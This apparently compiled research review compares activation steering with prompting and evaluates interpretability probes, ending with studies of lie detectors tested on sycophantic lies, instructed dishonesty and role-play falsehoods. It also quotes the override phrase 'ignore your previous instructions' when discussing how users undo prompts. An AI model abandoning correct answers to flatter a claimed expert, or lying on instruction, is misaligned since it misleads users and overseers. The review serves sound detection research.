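With no examples in the prompt, the function vector raised average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5% on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and from 8.2% to 83.8% on Llama 2 70B. These figures include only the words that each model got right when given ten examples, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector can bring out.

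*In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) copied the whole activation at one layer, called a task vector, from a prompt with examples and used it to overwrite the activation at the same layer in a prompt without examples. On seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters, this kept about 80–90% of the accuracy that the examples gave.

Unlike DoLa, both methods were already known to work on models from three families. Da Silva and colleagues tested them on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. They used 11 tasks: antonyms, past tenses, capital cities, and translation between English and four other languages in both directions. They computed new vectors for each model, so they tested the procedure rather than a particular vector. For each model and task, they divided the accuracy with the vector and no examples by the accuracy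 with five examples. The table gives the percentage of model–task combinations that reached each level of this ratio.

| Method | At least 50% of five-example accuracy | At least 75% | At least 90% | At least 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, searched settings | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

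With the default number of heads and strength, function vectors recovered less than half of the five-example accuracy in most combinations, even at the best layer. Searching over settings helped a lot, but it makes the result too optimistic. For a 32-layer model, the search covers about 2,000 settings (up to 8 head counts, 8 strengths and 32 layers), and the reported score is the best one on a test set of only 50 word pairs. With settings fixed in advance, the rates would probably be lower than 76% and 52%.

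The same search undermines the claim that language models store this kind of task in a few heads, though the GPT-J results alone would have supported it. On the capital-cities task, two of GPT-J's 448 heads were enough for nearly its best result. Mistral 7B v0.3 needed 128 of its 1,024 heads before the vector had any effect, and results kept improving up to 512.

Da Silva and colleagues compared models by number of layers, number of heads, vocabulary size and other design choices, and found no clear pattern that explained which models responded. Function vectors worked better on average in models with chat or instruction training than in the base versions, but task vectors worked worse. Task vectors worked reasonably well in all seven models with at least 13 billion parameters, while DoLa had no useful effect in the three models with 70 billion or more.

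### Why a later study looks more favourable

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) reports better results with a simpler kind of function vector, the difference between mean activations with and without examples. The tests covered 12 tasks and six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: the base and instruction-trained versions of Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Mistral. Steering raised average accuracy by 25 to 41 points, depending on the model, and lowered it in at most 1% of cases.

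The two studies disagree less than these figures suggest, because Nadaf tests whether steering improves accuracy at all, while Da Silva and colleagues test whether it can replace examples in the prompt. Suppose a model scores 20% without examples, 40% with the vector and 90% with five examples. Nadaf would count a gain of 20 points. Da Silva and colleagues would count a failure, because the vector recovered only 44% of the five-example accuracy.

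The low rate of harm Nadaf reports also depends on his method, which was to try at least eight strengths at every layer and report the best accuracy. A weak vector at an insensitive layer would barely change accuracy, so the best of many settings will rarely be worse than no steering. The result shows that a harmless setting nearly always exists, but not that a setting chosen on one model or task would be harmless on another.

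Nadaf also acknowledges that his averages can hide anti-steerable inputs. If steering corrects 45 of a model's 60 errors on 100 words but makes 10 of its 40 right answers wrong, the score still rises from 40 to 75.

His results also vary greatly between models of similar size. Steered accuracy at naming a word's category ("animal" for "dog", for example) was 8.5% for the base Llama model and 90.2% for the base Gemma model. Accuracy at capitalising a word was between 41% and 87% for the Llama and Gemma models but below 9% for both Mistral models. Steering tended to work best where the model already did fairly well without it, with correlations between 0.72 and 0.87. Some of the variation between models may therefore reflect what each model can do, not just how it responds to a vector.

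A steering effect can also be consistent across models but very small. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) compares vectors for particular languages with random vectors on XNLI, a multilingual test of whether one sentence follows from another. The language vectors scored higher on every model, but only by 0.19 to 1.29 points. The random vectors all had length 1, regardless of the length of the language vectors, so some of the difference could come from vector length. On multilingual mathematics problems, where the random vectors matched the language vectors in length, the gap was larger, with the language vectors scoring 65.87 and the random vectors 62.43.

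### Models as a sample

Trott proposes treating the models in a study as a sample, which helps in interpreting the DoLa results. MC1 rose on two of the ten models in the replication, so a researcher who picked three of the ten at random would have a 53% chance of including at least one of those two. If researchers published only when they found a gain, readers would mostly see the successes. Chuang and colleagues show no sign of having selected models this way, since they reported every LLaMA size and the failure on GPT-2 Medium. But researchers often choose a model because earlier papers used it, which can also make successes overrepresented if the method was developed on that model.

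Testing several related models provides less evidence than testing the same number of unrelated ones. The four LLaMA models share a design and much of their training data. In the original work on Inference-Time Intervention, Alpaca and Vicuna were both built from LLaMA, so success on all three was closer to one observation than to three independent ones. The 36 models in Da Silva and colleagues' test also include several versions of the same model, so a percentage over all 36 gives more weight to the families with the most versions. Separate results for each family would show whether a few families account for most of the successes, which is one reason to report how the models were chosen.

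The model sizes tested also differ by method. The DoLa replication used only models with about 7 to 8 billion or 70 to 72 billion parameters. The wider test of function and task vectors covered 1.5 billion to about 70 billion, while Nadaf's covered only 7 to 9 billion. All of these are open models released by the end of 2024. In this range, task vectors became more reliable as model size increased, while DoLa became less useful, so the results show no common trend that could be extended to larger or newer models.

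## Does steering still beat prompting when side effects are counted?

A steering method can raise scores on several benchmarks and models and still not be worth using, because adding a sentence to the prompt might raise them more. For example, if a steering vector raises a truthfulness score from 40 to 50 but the instruction "Answer truthfully" raises it to 52, the vector's gain is not a reason to choose it over the prompt.

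The choice between steering and prompting also depends on the damage each does, which is hard to judge without a comparison. Some damage comes with the behaviour itself. For example, a model that mentions bridges in every answer will drift off the question more often, whether it was steered or prompted to do so. Only damage beyond that of a prompt with the same effect counts against a steering vector.

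### Steering against a written instruction

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve ways of making a model bring up a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while it answers an unrelated request. The tests used two open chat models from Google, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 500 concepts for each of two layers per model. Methods that needed training data had 144 examples per concept, half of which contained the concept. The prompting baseline put an instruction, written by a language model for each concept, before the user's request. The fine-tuning baselines trained the model on responses that contained the concept.

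A language model judged each steered response and gave it 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept (C), relevance to the request (I) and fluency (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

overall = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F), or 0 if any of them is 0

A fluent response that is full of the concept but only loosely relevant to the request scores 3 / (1/2 + 1/1 + 1/2) = 1.5. If it ignores the request, it scores 0, although its ordinary average is 1.33. A good answer that never mentions the concept also scores 0.

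The overall score is calculated for each response before averaging, which lowers the scores of inconsistent methods. If every response gets 1 for concept, 1 for relevance and 2 for fluency, the overall score is 1.2. If half the responses instead get 2 for concept and 0 for relevance, and the other half get the reverse, the three averages are the same but the overall score is 0.

Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths for each steering method and concept. They chose the best one on five requests and scored it on five others, with these results:

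| Method | Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.637 | 0.714 | not tested | not tested |
| LoRA | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference of means | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
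| SAE feature | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Probe direction | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.108 | 0.099 |

Although prompting doesn't act on a particular layer, its scores differ between columns because each layer has its own list of concepts. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of extra weights. ReFT-r1 is a steering vector that Wu and colleagues trained to both detect and produce a concept. It was the only steering method that came close to the fine-tuning baselines. The usual difference of means scored less than a third as much as prompting on average.

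The finding that fine-tuning beats steering depends partly on how LoReFT is classified. LoReFT trains a small edit to the activations and leaves the model's weights unchanged, so it is steering by this report's definition, but Wu and colleagues count it as fine-tuning. If it counts as steering, the best steering method beat LoRA everywhere and tied with prompting on the smaller model. Prompting was still well ahead on the larger model. Its score improved by about half from the smaller model to the larger one, probably because the larger model follows instructions better, while most of the steering methods hardly improved.

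Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did worse than the much simpler difference of means, even though each concept came from a list of SAE feature labels and so had a matching feature. Wu and colleagues attribute part of this to the labels, which were generated automatically and tend to describe particular words instead of broader ideas. Choosing the feature that best detected the concept in the training examples didn't help. It averaged 0.157, against 0.165 for the feature with the matching label. The probe direction was also among the worst at steering, despite being among the best at detecting concepts.

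### Damage that the harmonic mean misses

The relevance score measures only whether a response is on topic, so a false answer can get full marks. For example, "Eleven planets orbit the Sun, and you can see several of them from the Golden Gate Bridge" is false, but it is fluent and relevant and clearly includes the concept.

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, looked for harmful side effects much further from the behaviour being steered. They released the benchmark in September 2025 and published a revised version at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. Its 18 datasets, one of which is TruthfulQA, cover nine areas related to safety, including refusal, bias, hallucination, social behaviour, reasoning and moral judgement. The researchers steered three models to refuse less, hallucinate less or show less bias, then tested the steered models on the other areas.

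They computed two quantities, where y is the unsteered score on a dataset and y′ is the steered score:

effectiveness = average of (y′ − y) / (1 − y) over the target datasets

entanglement = √(average of (y′ − y)² over all the other datasets)

Raising a target score from 0.60 to 0.80 closes half of the gap to 1.0, so effectiveness is 0.5. If the scores on four other datasets change by +0.10, −0.10, 0 and 0, entanglement is √(0.02/4), or about 0.07. Squaring the changes stops rises and falls from cancelling out, but it also counts improvements as much as losses, so entanglement measures side effects whether or not they are harmful.

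Spillover was largest in Llama-3.1-8B, where entanglement was above 10% for social behaviours (such as flattering the user or claiming human traits) and for moral and political judgement, compared with about 5% in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Reasoning hardly changed, with entanglement below 2% in every case. Some individual effects were much larger than these averages. Social behaviours worsened by up to 76%, and suppressing refusal worsened moral judgement by up to 26%. Someone trying to reduce hallucinations would have had little reason to test political views, but steering against hallucination moved the models' political answers by anything from 25% to the right to 28% to the left, with Llama and Gemma moving in opposite directions.

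No method had the best trade-off between effectiveness and side effects for every target. DIM and ACE, which remove a difference-of-means direction from the activations, were the most effective at suppressing refusal, but they also disturbed social behaviour every time. When the target was unsupported claims in Llama, a PCA vector also reduced contradictions of the supplied text, while contrastive activation addition made them worse.

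Siu and colleagues also rank the methods by dividing effectiveness by entanglement, but this ratio can rank a method highly even when it does very little. For example, an effectiveness of 0.04 with an entanglement of 0.005 would give a ratio of 8. One of the highest ratios in the benchmark, 8.37, came from using a method called LAT to reduce bias in Qwen, yet no method had an effectiveness above 0.2 on bias.

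Some of the spillover depends on how strongly the model is steered. By default, Siu and colleagues rejected any steering setting that changed the model's next-token probabilities too much on ordinary requests. Without this filter, steering worked better on refusal and hallucination, but spillover often more than doubled. For refusal, steering only when a prompt resembled the target cases kept the full effect, with spillover close to the filtered level. This approach failed for bias because the bias questions looked too much like ordinary requests, so the steering switched on when it shouldn't have.

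Researchers can't easily predict side effects by comparing steering vectors. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measures how steering each of 67 behaviours affects the others in three models. Often, steering towards behaviour A increased B, while steering towards B reduced A. Similarity between two vectors is the same in both directions, so it can't account for this difference. It explained at most 23% of the side effects.

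Neither of these two studies of side effects shows whether prompting would be safer than steering. A prompt that stopped Llama from refusing might also change its moral judgement. Researchers have to measure the side effects of both methods to find out.

### Curves in place of a single strength

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, made that comparison in October 2026 with a benchmark called SteerScope. They tested 23 methods, including two kinds of prompting and two kinds of fine-tuning, on the same two Gemma models and one of the same concept lists as AxBench. SteerScope has 15 measures. One is the effect itself, called concept expression, on the 0–2 scale from AxBench. Three cover other languages and dependence on training data. The remaining eleven are side effects:

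- relevance and fluency
- MMLU, SuperGLUE (language understanding), simple mathematics problems and IFEval (exact instructions, such as a word limit)
- TruthfulQA
- two measures of social bias
- compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones

The combined score is the plain average of eleven side-effect losses, each divided by the length of its scale. If fluency falls from 1.8 to 1.4 on its 0–2 scale, the loss is 0.4/2 = 0.20. If MMLU accuracy falls from 0.60 to 0.54, the loss is 0.06. A combined score of 0.10 means the eleven measures got worse by an average of 10% of their scales.

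Most steering methods have an adjustable strength, so each one produces a curve of effect against side effects, while a prompt is a single point. With invented numbers, suppose prompting has an effect of 1.0 and a side-effect score of 0.04, and a vector has these results:

| Strength | Effect | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 0.12 |

Across the whole curve, the steering vector never has both a larger effect and smaller side effects than prompting, and at strength 2 it is worse on both. A paper would make steering look better than prompting if it reported only the effect at strength 3 or only the side effects at strength 1.

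Yang and colleagues found the same pattern in the real data. No activation-steering method had a larger effect than the prompting baseline on either model without also having larger combined side effects. The method that came closest to beating prompting was A-PSR, from Heyman and Vandeputte's *Steer Like the LLM* (2026). At its chosen strength, it raised concept expression by 1.30 points on Gemma-2-9B with a side-effect score of 0.12, and by 1.20 points on Gemma-2-2B with a score of 0.11.

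A-PSR had a larger effect than prompting, so neither method was better on both effect and side effects. The choice between them depends on how much damage someone will accept for a stronger effect. Prompting has a clearer advantage over simpler steering methods. In a test on English requests with Gemma-2-9B, difference of means raised concept expression by 0.46 and lowered relevance by 0.38, while prompting raised concept expression by 1.08 and lowered relevance by 0.04.

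Yang and colleagues also included a random baseline, made by shuffling the labels on the training examples before taking the difference of means. The prompting baseline already tests whether a method is worth using, and this one tests whether the direction matters. In the same English test, the random vector raised the overall score by 0.03. Two published methods, Spherical Steering and AUSteer, did no better. They might do better at another layer or with other settings, but if they had been compared only with the unsteered model, small changes like these could have looked like weak successes.

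### Why a prompt may do less damage

A fixed steering vector makes the same change to the activations at every token. Heyman and Vandeputte measured how a prompt changes the activations by running the same response with and without the instruction and subtracting. The change was large at some tokens and almost absent at others. If a model needs steering at only a few points in a response, steering it just as strongly everywhere else could disrupt the response for no benefit.

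Their method learns where to push:

h′ = h + α · max(0, w·h + b) · z

Here z is the steering vector, and w and b are learned numbers that set how much of z the method adds at each token. If w·h + b is 1.5 at one token and −0.4 at the next, the method adds 1.5αz to the first activation and nothing to the second. Heyman and Vandeputte trained the method to imitate a prompted model. A-PSR makes this change in every layer.

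In SteerScope, A-PSR learned from the same kind of machine-written instructions as the prompting baseline, so it is in effect a copy of prompting with adjustable strength. This may explain both why it did so well and why increasing the strength added side effects. The result supports steering as a way to control a model, but it doesn't show that A-PSR captures the concept better than the model's own response to an instruction does.

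### What equal weighting does to the verdict

With eleven equal weights, social bias counts for two elevenths of the side-effect score and mathematics for one. Someone building a mathematics tutor would give mathematics more weight, and that can change how the methods compare. Suppose there are only two side effects. Prompting has an effect of 1.0, a relevance loss of 0.02 and a mathematics loss of 0.10. A steering vector has an effect of 1.2, a relevance loss of 0.20 and a mathematics loss of 0.05. With equal weights, the side-effect scores are 0.06 for prompting and 0.125 for the vector, so the vector has both the larger effect and the larger side effects. If mathematics gets 90% of the weight, the scores are 0.092 for prompting and 0.065 for the vector, so the vector has the larger effect and the smaller side effects.

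To see how much this matters, Yang and colleagues drew a million random sets of weights from each of three distributions and counted how often some other method had both a larger effect and a lower side-effect score than prompting.

| Kind of weights | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Close to equal | 0% | 0% |
| Any mixture equally likely | 0.17% | 0.08% |
| Mostly on a few measures | 11.4% | 7.9% |

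The conclusion therefore doesn't come from using equal weights. It is less certain for people who care about only one or two side effects, and individual steering methods beat prompting on particular abilities. Reweighting also can't correct for side effects missing from the list, such as the political shifts in SteeringSafety.

An average can also hide which measures got worse. A score of 0.12 could mean that all eleven measures got worse by 12% of their scales, or that two got worse by 66% and the rest didn't change. Improvements also cancel losses in an average, which SteeringSafety prevents by squaring the differences.

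At low strengths, some steering vectors did raise MMLU accuracy on Gemma-2-2B. Reversing the vectors removed the gain or turned it into a loss, so a small disturbance of any kind doesn't explain it. The vectors represented ordinary concepts unrelated to truthfulness, which is another reason to be cautious about the MMLU gain that Li and colleagues reported for ITI in 2023.

### Requests in other languages

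Yang and colleagues trained each method on English, then tested it at the same strength on requests in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. They measured retention, the average gain in overall score across the four other languages divided by the gain in English.

| Model and method | Overall gain, English | Overall gain, other languages | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, prompting | 0.84 | 0.85 | 100% |
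| Gemma-2-2B, A-PSR | 0.95 | 0.87 | 92% |
| Gemma-2-2B, difference of means | 0.22 | 0.10 | 46% |
| Gemma-2-9B, prompting | 1.03 | 0.98 | 95% |
| Gemma-2-9B, A-PSR | 1.18 | 1.13 | 96% |
| Gemma-2-9B, difference of means | 0.35 | 0.30 | 88% |

On the smaller model, prompting kept all of its overall gain when moved from English to the other languages, while difference of means kept less than half. The difference-of-means vector still produced the concept about as often, with a concept gain of 0.31 points in both settings, but its relevance loss rose from 0.27 to 0.61 and its fluency loss rose from 0.26 to 0.58. A transfer test that measured only the target behaviour would have missed these added losses.

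On the larger model, the gap in retention was only 7 percentage points, so the 46% figure doesn't describe difference of means in general. The choice of layer may explain some of the contrast between the models. Yang and colleagues steered both at layer 20, about three-quarters of the way through the smaller model and halfway through the larger one. In AxBench, difference of means worked better at layer 10 of the smaller model.

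### Weaknesses in the comparison

GPT-4o-mini assigns three of the scores, including the one for the effect itself. Yang and colleagues rely on a check from AxBench in which five people each rated 30 responses. The model's ratings had a correlation of 0.58 with the human ratings, about the same as the 0.57 between the humans, though neither correlation is high. Random errors would mostly average out over 500 concepts, but a consistent bias would not, such as higher marks for the blunt mentions that one method tends to produce. Most of the other side effects, such as changes in MMLU and mathematics scores, are measured without a judge.

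The two models are small, come from the same family and date from 2024. AxBench used the same two models, judge and prompt-writing template, so its agreement with SteerScope adds little independent support.

Yang and colleagues also chose each method's strength on the same requests that they used for scoring. This favours methods with an adjustable strength over prompting, which has only one setting. The curves have a similar bias, since a method with 14 points has more chances to beat prompting than a method with one. Steering failed to beat prompting despite these advantages, which makes the finding more convincing. However, SteerScope also biases the comparison against steering by using one strength for all concepts at each point on a curve, while AxBench chose a strength for each concept. Separate strengths might reduce the damage on concepts that need only weak steering.

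In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) avoided the selection problem by fixing everything before the final test. He steered seven behaviours in four models from three families, and for each one chose the steering strength that had the largest effect while keeping lost accuracy within a limit. The limit is similar to the utility gate in FaithSteer-BENCH, but Raj applied it separately to MMLU and two other benchmarks, using the pessimistic end of each margin of error. He then tested the chosen strengths on new questions.

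The effects on behaviour were consistent across the two sets of questions, with a rank correlation of 0.945, but the limits on damage were met less reliably. With a limit of 1 percentage point, only 37.5% of the chosen settings still had a clear effect and stayed within the limit on the new questions. With a limit of 3 points, 72.7% did.

Some of the failures at the 1-point limit are probably noise. Suppose steering changes 8% of the answers on a 1,500-question benchmark, half for the better and half for the worse. The true loss is zero, but the margin of error is more than 1 point, so this harmless setting would usually fail. Testing a limit this tight requires more questions. Settings that passed could still damage abilities outside the three protected benchmarks. Raj found that steering clearly beat random and shuffled directions, but his results don't show whether a prompt would have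 done less damage.

None of these comparisons tests a truthfulness vector against a truthfulness prompt while also measuring side effects. AxBench and SteerScope mostly use topics that a model can easily mention when prompted. A model prompted to avoid popular misconceptions may fail to identify which of its answers are misconceptions, so prompting could have a smaller advantage for truthfulness.

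### When steering may still be the better choice

The best argument for steering is that developers can adjust its strength. With a steering vector, they can choose a weak effect with almost no side effects or a very strong effect with more side effects. Rewording a prompt gives much less precise control.

A-PSR also beats the main prompting baseline on narrower scores. In SteerScope's English test, A-PSR raised AxBench's overall score by 0.95 on the smaller model, compared with 0.84 for prompting, and by 1.18 on the larger one, compared with 1.03. Heyman and Vandeputte also report that their methods compare well with prompting on AxBench and on a test of steering a model's persona. A-PSR may well be the better choice for applications where only concept, relevance and fluency matter.

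This advantage depends on having enough training data. When Yang and colleagues gave A-PSR 24 examples per concept instead of 144, prompting had the larger gain on both models. Difference of means keeps more of its effect with few examples, although the effect is small to begin with.

Whether steering can reach stronger effects than prompting also depends on the prompt. SteerScope's second prompting baseline is a single sentence telling the model to include the concept even if the answer makes no sense. On Gemma-2-9B, this prompt raised concept expression by 1.45 points in the English test, slightly more than A-PSR's 1.41 at its chosen strength, but with a larger loss of relevance. On Gemma-2-2B, it raised concept expression by only 0.77 points, compared with A-PSR's 1.31, so the case for steering is stronger on the model that follows instructions less well.

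Steering might also be harder for users to override than prompting. A model may obey a user who writes "ignore your previous instructions", but the user can't directly switch off a vector that the developer adds to the activations. Heyman and Vandeputte mention this as an advantage of steering. SteerScope includes harmful requests, but it doesn't test whether users can undo the steered behaviour by prompting. Steering could do better on such a test even where prompting has fewer side effects.

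## How are methods that read a model's internals compared across tasks?

Steering changes a model's answers, so researchers can evaluate it by scoring those answers. Other interpretability methods produce an explanation of part of the model, or a detector that flags certain outputs, without changing the answers. Researchers need another way to check whether the explanation is right or the detector works, and testing on only one dataset has misled them here too.

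### One neuron with several apparent meanings

BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, can turn a sentence into a vector of 768 numbers. Each position in the vector is a neuron. Researchers often find out what a neuron stands for by running many sentences through the model and reading the ones that give the neuron its highest values.

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) compares the sentences from different datasets that most strongly activated neuron 221 in BERT's last layer. The top sentences from Quora were questions about what particular songs meant. Those from Wikipedia began with a date and described an event, and those from novels described a character taking an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. Any one of these lists would have supported a confident label for the neuron, but the three labels have nothing in common.

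Two annotators then judged sets of ten sentences without knowing which sets were top-scoring and which were random. Both found a pattern in 80% of the top-scoring sets for neurons, but in only 14% of the random sets. They also found one in 82% of the top-scoring sets for random directions, which nobody would expect to encode a concept. A pattern is therefore weak evidence that a neuron encodes a concept. Across four text collections, the annotators found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron. That average may rest on few neurons, because the reported counts add up to 25 sets of sentences, while 25 neurons on four collections would need 100.

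The main cause seems to be that each collection occupies its own region of the vector space. Suppose each vector has two entries and the neuron is the first. Quora sentences about songs lie near (0.9, 2) and those about cooking near (0.2, 2). Wikipedia sentences about dated events lie near (0.9, −2) and those about rivers near (0.2, −2). Ranking by the first entry puts songs at the top for Quora and dated events at the top for Wikipedia, although the neuron's value is about 0.9 for both. Sentences with nearby vectors also tend to share a topic, so the top ten will often resemble one another whatever direction a researcher picks.

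Some directions probably do keep their meaning across collections of text. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided each of four collections into fifths by a neuron's value and checked whether a word became steadily more or less frequent from one fifth to the next. Within a single collection, 23–30% of neuron–word pairs showed such a trend, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% showed one in all four collections. That is still more than chance would produce, since four trends would rarely coincide, but a test on one collection would have suggested more than ten times as many general directions.

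Bolukbasi and colleagues recommended testing every interpretation on several datasets. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) later argued that its findings might avoid the illusion because it studied neurons that promote one specific next token and used prompts from at least two kinds of text. It conceded that the illusion could return if a neuron reached its highest values in only one kind of text.

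### How a probe can learn the wrong rule

If every training statement looks like "Paris is in France" or "Paris is in Japan", a probe could separate true from false by detecting whether the two names usually occur together. The same rule would misclassify both "Paris is not in France" and "Paris is not in Japan".

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple affirmative facts had nearly perfect AUCs from layer 4 onwards. On negated versions of the same facts, their AUC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10 (guessing gives 0.5), so they ranked false statements above true ones. Probes from the middle layers handled both forms well. A researcher who tested only affirmative facts would have no reason to prefer a middle layer to layer 5.

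### Training one probe on 41 datasets

A wider mix of training data should make such rules less useful to the probe. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) first tested a probe trained only on TruthfulQA. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, it classified 82.28% of held-out TruthfulQA answers correctly but averaged 54.44% on eight other datasets, where guessing gives 50%. Asking the model whether each answer was correct gave 63.31%. Inference-Time Intervention chose its attention heads with probes of this kind.

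They then trained probes on 41 datasets covering 14 kinds of task. The eight test datasets, which included Natural Questions and TriviaQA, covered three other kinds: short factual answers, summaries and sentence completion. For each training dataset, they found the one or two attention heads whose activations best separated right from wrong answers, then joined the activations of all the chosen heads into one vector. The "hyperplane" of the title is a linear probe's flat boundary in the space of these vectors.

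| Method | Average accuracy on new kinds of task | Average accuracy with training data from the test datasets too |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, logistic regression | 69.24% | 79.06% |
| Probe, difference of means | 70.47% | 71.64% |
| Asking the model | 64.76% | 68.66% |
| Probability of the answer | 60.92% | 67.53% |
| Fine-tuning the whole model | 77.67% | 85.19% |

The variety of datasets mattered more than the number of examples, and ten examples from each dataset worked about as well as 800. The probes' advantage over the better of the two simple baselines depended on the model. For the difference-of-means probe, it was 12.81 points on Mistral-7B but only 1.23 on Llama-2-13B-Chat.

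These results show that part of what the probes learned applies to new kinds of task. Liu and colleagues make the stronger claim that they are encouraging evidence for a universal boundary between true and false. On XSum, a set of news summaries, logistic regression rose from 63.98% to 90.20% once its training data included XSum. A large part of what separated right from wrong on XSum was therefore specific to that dataset. GPT-4 also wrote many of the false answers in both the training and the test datasets, and a probe could have learned to recognize GPT-4's wording. Joining many heads into one vector also makes the result harder to interpret, since the probe might rely mostly on one head for trivia and another for summaries. Liu and colleagues did not steer along the direction they found, so their results don't show whether the model uses it.

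### Lies that truth probes miss

Researchers have more recently tested whether a truth probe can also detect lying. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B with five kinds of true and false statements: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the other four, but the AUC was only about 0.55 on two kinds of lying.

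In the sycophantic lies, the model had abandoned its original answer to a science or mathematics question to agree with a user who claimed expertise. Probes transferred better to these lies in the model's base version (AUC 0.74) than after chat training (AUC 0.62), so a transfer result can depend on the stage of training.

In the second, the model's prompt included an instruction to pretend to be dishonest. A true statement then counted as a lie, because the user expected a false one.

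A probe trained on all the domains together did well on each one, but its test examples came from those same domains. One direction can therefore work for all the known cases, but this result doesn't show that it would catch a new kind of lie. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* warns that new kinds may escape even broadly trained detectors. General and narrow directions also coexist. After the researchers removed the general directions from the activations, new probes could still classify their own domain but performed close to chance on the others. A general direction may therefore exist even when probes transfer poorly between two datasets, and good transfer doesn't rule out other directions.

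The ordinary cosine similarity between two probes' weights explained 56% of the variation in transfer. An adjusted version explained 98%:

similarity = w_AᵀΣw_B / √(w_AᵀΣw_A · w_BᵀΣw_B)

Here w_A and w_B are the weights of probes trained on datasets A and B, and Σ is the covariance of the activations in the test dataset. Suppose w_A = (1, 1) and w_B = (1, −1). These are at right angles, so their ordinary cosine similarity is 0. If the first entry of the activations has a variance of 100, the second has a variance of 1, and the two are uncorrelated, the adjusted similarity is 99/101, or 0.98. It is high because the outputs of both probes depend almost entirely on the first entry, which they weight equally. This may be one reason why ordinary cosine similarity predicted the transfer of steering vectors so unreliably. The formula is less useful for forecasting transfer, because fitting w_B requires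 labelled examples from B, which a researcher could use to measure transfer directly.

### Testing lie detectors on role-play

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tests eight published probes on answers from three models. For each question, a model gave a true answer as an ordinary assistant and a false one while playing a character. The 15 characters included a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from George Orwell's *1984*. The first author checked the final dataset of 8,916 answers by hand.

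If each answer keeps its own prompt, a probe can succeed just by detecting the character's prompt, so in a second test the researchers placed both answers after that prompt. They also built a "compliance" test in which the right answer breaks an instruction and the wrong one follows it. For example, when the model has to add 7 and 6 and put the result in square brackets, the candidate answers are "(13)" and "[11]".

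The table gives AUCs on Llama 3.3 70B, using the researchers' names for the probes. For the second row, they adapted the truth probe in the fifth row to a chat layout.

| Probe | Training data | Own prompts | Shared character prompt | Compliance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cundy DolusChat | True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Marks/Bürger Lie | True and false statements in a chat layout | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
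| Zou RepE | Facts after an instruction to be honest or untruthful | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.069 |
| Goldowsky-Dill Roleplay | Stories in which a character has a reason to lie or be honest | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Marks/Bürger Truth | True and false statements without a chat layout | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.070 |
| Goldowsky-Dill RepE | Facts after an instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
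| Cooney Did-You-Lie | The model's reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| New probe | True and false statements, plus questions with an instruction to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

Two more probes, each built from a single pair of "yes" and "no" answers, failed even when each answer had its own prompt. Two others had AUCs of 0.86 and 0.90 in that setting, but both fell below 0.5 when the answers shared a prompt.

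von Klinski and colleagues present this mainly as a comparison of training data, but the data can't explain every difference. The two RepE probes learned from almost the same examples, with "untruthful" in one set of instructions and "dishonest" in the other, yet scored 0.824 and 0.438 with the shared prompt. They also used different methods to find the direction and different rules for choosing the layer.

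The compliance results suggest that the older probes partly detect obedience. But this can't fully explain the failures on role-play, where a true answer also goes against the prompt. The DolusChat probe had one of the worst scores on the compliance test but the best score of any older probe with the shared prompt. On another model, Gemma 4 31B, the Did-You-Lie probe was nearly perfect on compliance and on two similar tests but scored only 0.171 with the shared prompt. The researchers conclude that other misleading cues probably remain.

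Their own probe scored at least 0.900 on role-play in all three models. Its perfect score on the compliance test is less impressive, as they acknowledge, because they built its training data to break the link between truth and compliance. They also designed the probe to fix weaknesses they had found in the other probes, so lies from a new source would be a fairer test.

### When two benchmarks disagree about what a lie is

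A true sentence counts as honest in the role-play test, whatever character the model is playing, but as a lie in the test where the user expects falsehoods. A probe that tracked only literal truth could not pass both. A probe that tracked obedience would do well in the second test, although the role-play study treats obedience as a misleading cue. So the direction that worked in every domain of *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* must respond to more than literal truth, and "truth direction" may be the wrong name for it.

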